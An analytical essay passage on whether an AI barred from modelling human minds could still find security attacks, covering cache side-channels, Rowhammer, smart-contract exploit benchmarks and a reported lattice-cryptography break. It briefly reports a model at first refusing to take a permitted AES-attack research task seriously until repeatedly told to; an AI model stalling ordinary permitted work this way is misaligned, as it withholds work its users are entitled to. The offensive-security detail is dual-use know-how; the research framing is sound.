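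The models got worse at reasoning about mental states and at pragmatic reasoning, working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Both declines were larger than when the researchers switched off the same number of units that hadn't responded to the difference. Performance on basic language tests didn't clearly decline, but the researchers couldn't establish from the data that it fell less than pragmatic reasoning did.

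Some of the models also got worse at entity tracking, which means following the state of objects as a text describes changes to them. An AI reading code does something similar when it follows a variable's value from one instruction to the next. Nobody has tested whether removing theory of mind from a model would make it worse at finding flaws in programs, but this result gives some reason to worry that it would.

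Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, did comparable damage by altering as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters. The model got worse at theory of mind, at copying a sequence accurately and at a general knowledge test. The sensitive parameters were closely tied to the way many models represent word order, and Wu and colleagues found none in models that represent it differently. The changes may have damaged general mechanisms that theory-of-mind tests depend on, rather than anything specific to modelling minds.

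It would also be hard to check whether a removal had worked, because how a model talks about minds is a poor guide to what it can infer about them. Developers often train models not to claim that they are conscious. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that this tendency is separate from theory of mind. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), researchers disabled the safety mechanisms that suppress such claims. The models then attributed much more of a mind to themselves, but their scores on two theory-of-mind tests hardly changed. An inspector enforcing the ban would therefore learn little from a model's refusal to discuss what people think, and would learn more by testing whether it can predict what someone will do, such as where they will look for their keys.

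## Which attacks an AI under the ban could find

An AI that passed such an inspection would know a great deal about machines and very little about people. Suppose engineers gave it a verified system's code, the proof, the list of assumptions and some hardware to test, and asked it to find attacks before a criminal did. The following argument suggests that the ban would cost it less than one might expect:

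1. To foresee an attack, the AI has to find an assumption that can fail, a way to make it fail, and the resulting loss.
2. In physical attacks, the assumption and the way to break it are facts about devices, and the specification defines the loss.
3. In many economic attacks, the loss is a sum of money that the AI can compute from the contract, so searching for profit is enough.
4. In attacks on people, the AI can trace what happens once somebody is deceived, but how to deceive them, and how likely that is to work, depends on minds.

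If all this is right, an AI under the ban could find most physical attacks and many economic ones, but only the consequences of a deception.

### How specific a warning has to be

seL4's list of assumptions says that the hardware works as the model predicts. Anyone could have copied out that line and added "unless it doesn't", but this would not have foreseen Rowhammer. A useful warning has to say roughly what an attacker would do to the memory and what he would gain. It doesn't have to predict every detail, such as which program the attacker overwrites. A reasonable standard is that an engineer could test the warning or choose a defence because of it.

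This definition of foresight doesn't consider whether anyone would carry out the attack. A warning about Rowhammer is correct even if no criminal ever uses the technique, but a thousand such warnings, unranked, wouldn't help much.

Finding a weakness may be harder than exploiting it. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built EVMbench, a test of AI agents on flaws in smart contracts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the best model at finding flaws detected 45.6% of 120, while the best at exploiting them succeeded 72% of the time. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* reports that the exploitation test used only 24 flaws, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. A plausible reason for the gap is that an agent trying to drain a contract can check after each attempt whether any money moved,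 while an agent reading code for flaws has no such signal that it is getting closer.

### A guessing game against a cache

Physical attacks often provide a signal of this kind. *AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, to find cache attacks. In its game, a victim program has a secret, which is the memory address it will access. At each step the learning program can read one of its own addresses and see whether the data was in the cache, let the victim run, or guess the secret. In some versions it can also flush a cache line. A correct guess adds 1 point, a wrong guess subtracts 1, and every step subtracts 0.01, which favours short attacks. The learning program started without examples of attacks or a description of the cache, and nothing in the game represented a person.

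Luo and colleagues ran the program on three Intel processors. For most of the caches they tested, Intel had not documented the rule for choosing which line to evict. A human expert may need 100 hours to work out such a rule before designing an attack. The program found working attacks within several hours, and their guesses were correct at least 99.3% of the time. The test was easier than a real attack because the attacker and the victim ran inside a single process.

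One of AutoCAT's simulated targets was the partition-locked cache, which lets a program lock its own lines so that an attacker can't evict them. Earlier researchers had formally analysed a simplified model of this cache and concluded that it was secure if the attacker and victim shared no addresses. AutoCAT broke it in training runs of about an hour. The victim's locked line never leaves the cache, but using it changes the cache's record of which lines were used recently. That record affects which line the cache evicts next, and the attacker can observe the difference. The simplified model apparently left the record out. Other researchers had already published this attack, but AutoCAT rediscovered it without their paper.

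The program also found a new sequence when Luo and colleagues penalised it for causing cache misses in the victim, which some detectors watch for. The researchers developed the sequence into StealthyStreamline, an attack that leaked data on real processors up to 71% faster than the best comparable attack. People still had to recognise that the sequence was new and extend it to larger caches.

Learning made the search practical. For a cache set with eight lines, Luo and colleagues calculated that brute force would need about 369 million steps to find one standard attack, compared with about a million for their program.

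A later paper, *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025), notes that this method works on any cache as long as somebody defines the available actions and observations. That requirement is the method's main limit. Luo and colleagues gave the program a measurement of memory delays because they already knew that delays leak secrets. The program couldn't have discovered that fact, or looked for a leak through power consumption.

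*MACTA* trains attackers and detectors against each other. The strict reading of the ban might forbid this, since each side adapts to an opponent. But the opponent is a program with no human traits, so forbidding this training would do little to serve the ban's purpose.

### Effects that only a laboratory reveals

An AI that only reads documents would miss many physical attacks, such as the timing leak that remained on seL4 after the defences were in place. The ban doesn't forbid experiments, though, so an AI with access to hardware could measure such leaks.

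Automated search has worked well for finding attacks on memory chips. Blacksmith is a program that generates patterns of memory accesses, varying how often, when and how intensely it hammers each row, and checks whether any bits flip. *Poster: BLACKSMITH* (2022) reports flips on all 40 of the recently bought DDR4 modules it tested. That was 2.6 times as many modules as with the best earlier method, with 87 times as many flips on average. The program only has to compare the data it wrote to memory with the data it reads back, so it doesn't need any information about who might want to change that data.

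But Blacksmith's designers already knew that hammering flips bits. An AI testing memory at random before anyone knew this would probably have found nothing. Rows can be opened about 1.28 million times in total between refreshes. If the AI spread those openings evenly over a grid of 32,768 rows, each row would open about 39 times, far short of the 139,000 openings that Kim and colleagues needed.

The AI would therefore need a reason to concentrate on one or two rows. It could find one in electronics, since manufacturers had known for decades that neighbouring cells disturb each other. It could also ask what happens if an operation repeats as often as possible, much as Vanhoef asked what would happen if a Wi-Fi device installed its key twice. Neither route requires knowledge of people, so the ban adds little to the difficulty of discovering a new physical effect.

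The claim that the specification defines the loss is weaker. It holds for seL4, whose specification forbids one program from learning another's data. But when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that discards duplicate requests in IronFleet, the program still met its specification. An AI that knew only the specification would have had no reason to report a problem, whereas a person would guess that customers don't want to pay twice for one order. Under the ban, the system's users would have to write down everything they cared about, and would probably forget some of it.

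### Searching for profit

The search for profitable attacks on smart contracts is already largely automatic. *Smart Contract Fuzzing Towards Profitable Vulnerabilities* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Verite, a fuzzer, which is a program that tries huge numbers of varied inputs. Verite combines typical financial operations, looks for abnormal movements of funds, and then adjusts the amounts to increase the profit. On 12 targets, it made 1.01 to 11.45 times as much money in testing as the real attackers had. Auditors who used it found six previously unknown flaws.

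Looking for abnormal movements first probably helps, because following profit alone can lead a search away from an attack. In the example of the lender that relied on a pool's price, the attacker lost money on any purchase below 666,667 dollars, and lost the most, about 41,667 dollars, on a purchase of 333,333 dollars. A program that started with a small purchase and kept only the changes that improved its result would have reduced the purchase to nothing. It would have had to try a much larger purchase to find that the attack was profitable.

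The fuzzer in *Capturing Monetarily Exploitable Vulnerability in Smart Contracts via Auditor Knowledge-Learning Fuzzing* (2026) draws on the knowledge of human auditors. The ban could allow this if the knowledge concerned code, though such knowledge would also include some information about what auditors look for.

AI agents built on language models have since outperformed at least one fuzzer at this. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) gave language models tools for reading contracts and testing attacks on a copy of the blockchain. Their system exploited 17 of 27 contracts in a set of past cases, while the fuzzer ItyFuzz exploited 10.

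In a larger test at the end of 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each AI agent started with a million units of the blockchain's currency in a simulation, and an attack counted as a success if the agent gained at least 0.1 units. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, for 550 million simulated dollars. Some of these attacks might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also tried two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth 3,694 dollars in total. One flaw was in a function that was supposed to calculate a holder's rewards but also paid out tokens each time somebody called it. Running the cheaper model on every contract cost 3,476 dollars, slightly less than the flaws were worth.

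Models improved quickly after that. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the contracts from 12 attacks reported since the start of 2026. The model exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulation.

None of these tests required the attacker to predict what a person would do. *CyberChainBench* (2026) scores agents by dividing their profit by the profit of the original attack, and tells them to keep increasing the amounts until the profit stops growing. Finding that point is a calculation about balances, which even the strict reading of the ban allows.

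### When the sum depends on other people

A simulation like the one Xiao and colleagues used copies the blockchain at one moment, and from then on only the agent acts. This is realistic if the whole attack fits in one transaction, because nobody else can trade in the middle of it. It is less realistic if the attack takes longer, because rivals may trade first and the owners may notice and move the money.

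MakerDAO's auctions are a good test because bids of zero won only when nobody outbid them for ten minutes. A search for profit in a simulation without other bidders would have found this attack almost at once, since any bid would win. The designers could easily have dismissed the result as a flaw in the simulation, because real auctions had other bidders.

More data about people might not have helped. Before the crash, 97% of the auctions had raised enough to cover the debt, so an AI allowed to use recorded frequencies might have concluded that an empty auction was very unlikely. If it had instead been allowed to model profit-maximisers, it could have noticed that a sudden fall in the price of ether would raise transaction fees and leave bidders short of DAI at the same time.

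Prices raise a similar problem. An AI can compute what an exchange contract will pay for stolen tokens, because the exchange's formula and reserves are public, but not whether people will still want the tokens after news of the theft. This matters more to the thief than to the defender, who has lost the tokens either way. Where the defender's loss depends on a price, the AI can assume, as OVer does, that the error in the price is limited. Without a model of people, it could base that limit only on past errors or the cost of moving the price.

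Searching for profit is enough to find an attack when the attack is a single transaction and the assets have a dependable price. For longer attacks, the search can show that a loss is possible but not how other people will respond.

### What follows from a deception

Xiao and colleagues excluded social engineering and stolen keys from their benchmark as beyond their agents' abilities, so their results provide no evidence about attacks like the Bybit theft.

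An AI under the ban could still have found much of that attack by tracing the consequences of an altered web page as far as the replacement of the wallet's code. It couldn't have invented the stock-investment simulator that got the attackers into a developer's computer, or judged whether all three signers would skip the check on their devices.

Assuming that every principal may be compromised risks proving too much, because hardly any system is secure under that assumption. For example, three corrupt signers can empty any wallet that needs three signatures. It would be useless for an AI to report this about every such wallet, even though it is true.

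It is more useful to ask how few principals an attacker has to compromise to cause the loss. The AI can check each principal alone, then every pair, then every group of three. With 20 principals, that makes 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 groups, few enough for a computer to check. Bybit's owners presumably thought an attacker would have to compromise three principals to empty their wallet. If the signers all trust the page, compromising the page alone is enough. A warning that the number was one instead of three would have been specific and useful.

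But the count is only a rough guide to difficulty. Three careless signers may be easier to fool than one careful administrator, and an AI that can't represent carelessness can't tell when that is the case. The count also depends on what the AI treats as one principal, as it did with KelpDAO's verifier.

### The main cases under the three readings

The table shows how much of each attack an AI could find under the strict reading, and what the other two readings would add, assuming the AI is capable enough and has hardware to test on where necessary.

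| Case | Strict: no models of agents | Payoff: profit-maximisers too | Statistical: recorded frequencies too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | The whole attack | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Faulty RSA signature | The whole attack | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Cache attack on the KTH hypervisor | The whole attack | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Wi-Fi key installed twice | The whole attack | Nothing more | Nothing more |
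| Battering RAM | How the circuit board defeats the encryption | Which operators would profit from fitting one | How often insiders have tampered with machines |
| Lender that trusts a pool's price | The whole attack, given the market price | That somebody will probably try it | Little more |
| MakerDAO's zero bids | That a lone bid of zero wins | Why rivals might be unable to bid | Past turnout, which would have been misleading |
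| KelpDAO | That false data can release everything | What the thief could borrow and keep | How often developers run untrusted code |
| Bybit | What an altered page can do if the signers approve | That the theft pays and nobody can reverse it | How often signers skip the check, if anyone has recorded it |
| Vending machine that recorded PINs | That a copied card and a PIN are enough to withdraw cash | Whether the takings would exceed the cost | How many shoppers would type in a PIN, if anyone has recorded it |

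An AI under the ban is especially well suited to finding attacks that depend on knowledge of a system's design, such as the one on Wi-Fi, because finding them only requires reading.

The statistical reading adds less than one might expect. Companies rarely collect the most useful figures, such as how often signers skip a check, until something goes wrong. Even with those figures, the AI couldn't devise a new way to win a developer's trust.

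### An attack by a model that has read about people

The table lists the information each attack requires. It doesn't show whether an AI trained without models of people would be clever enough to use that information, and we can't tell from the most impressive recent attacks either.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It came from an international team that included researchers in Leiden and Amsterdam, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found. HAWK had been a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

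HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could break the scheme, but nobody knew whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Claude found such a symmetry, which reduced the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but they are much weaker than HAWK's designers thought.

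Like several earlier cases, this one required neither physical knowledge nor knowledge of incentives. The false assumption was about mathematics, and the symmetry would exist even if there were no people. This might suggest that an AI under the ban could have found the attack too.

But Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody knows which parts of it helped. Claude began with an extensive review of published research, in which people explain what they have tried and which questions they think matter. An Anthropic researcher also helped it keep track of ideas. Understanding what an author means may draw on the same abilities as understanding people, and Tsvilodub and colleagues' results give some reason to worry that removing those abilities would weaken technical skills too.

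Human writing may also hold a model back. In a related project, Anthropic asked Claude to improve the best attacks on a shortened version of AES. Claude at first refused to take the task seriously, partly because AES is the most studied cipher of its kind. A researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new, after which it made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster. Its reluctance presumably came from what people have written about AES, and a model trained without that writing might have needed less prompting.

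To find out how much the ban would limit an AI's ability to find attacks, somebody would have to train two models in the same way, except that one saw as little as possible about people, and then give both HAWK. I know of no such comparison. AutoCAT is closer to an AI under the ban than Claude is, because it started without any human text, but it can only play one game.

The AES result also shows why it helps to be able to run an attack to check it. Claude found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right, because the attack is far too slow to run. The attack on HAWK was much easier to check, since a demonstration can recover a key. An AI that couldn't represent what its readers know would probably write explanations that were harder to follow, so its users would depend even more on attacks they can run.

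### Ranking the gaps without knowing the attackers

An AI that found every gap would have to help its users decide which to close first. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* suggests that this is hard without understanding attackers. Somebody who attacks millions of people at once won't necessarily exploit each person's weakest point, because they have to spend effort on everyone, including the many who turn out to be worthless as targets. Many insecure habits, such as using a dog's name as a password, are therefore very hard to exploit profitably, even though some people with those habits would be profitable victims. An AI that judged only what was technically possible would fill its list with gaps like this.

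Costs and losses provide a partial answer. Let C be the cost of an attempt, G the gain if it succeeds, and p the chance of success. By Herley's rule that the expected gain must exceed the cost, p has to be greater than C/G. An AI can often estimate C/G without knowing anything about minds:

| Attack (costs and small gains invented) | Cost | Gain | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering the memory of a machine that guards little | $50,000 | $20,000 | Impossible, over 100% |
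| Deceiving a clerk in a small firm | $500 | $5,000 | 1 in 10 |
| A campaign like the one against Bybit | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000,000 | 1 in 1,500 |

No thief would hammer the first machine for money, even if success were certain. The wallet is clearly an urgent problem, because almost any plausible deception could succeed more often than once in 1,500 attempts. The AI can reach both conclusions without a theory of how people think. It can't judge the case of the clerk that way, because whether a deception works one time in ten depends on the clerk.

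You can also tell from an attack's technical details how well it scales. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost. The Wi-Fi attack isn't scalable, because the attacker has to be near each victim, but an attack on a smart contract may be scalable. In one of the cases that Xiao and colleagues tested, GPT-5 took 1.12 million simulated dollars, while Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.5 million, largely by attacking many contracts with the same flaw.

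Ranking is easiest for smart contracts. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs wealth to be visible and concentrated in a few hands. Wealth on a blockchain is often both. Xiao and colleagues found that the revenue from an attack depended mainly on how much the contract held, not on how complicated the attack was. Among 19 recently exploited contracts, two accounted for 92% of the money. Even under the strict reading, an AI could produce a decent ranking by looking up balances.

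This method has some weaknesses. The thief's gain can be much smaller than the victim's loss, as with the lender that trusted a pool's price. The AI should use the gain to judge whether a thief would try, and the loss to judge how much it matters. Vandals and spies may attack even if they can't profit. Costs also change. Running GPT-5 on a contract cost Xiao and colleagues an average of $1.22, so a gap that wasn't worth an expert's time a few years ago may now be worth looking for with a model.

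Defenders who can't estimate the costs can sometimes let attackers reveal them. *The Iterated Weakest Link* argues that it may be rational to let some attacks succeed instead of paying for every defence in advance. The defender can then close the gaps that attackers use. This could work for a bank that suffers many small frauds, but not for a wallet that one successful attack can empty.
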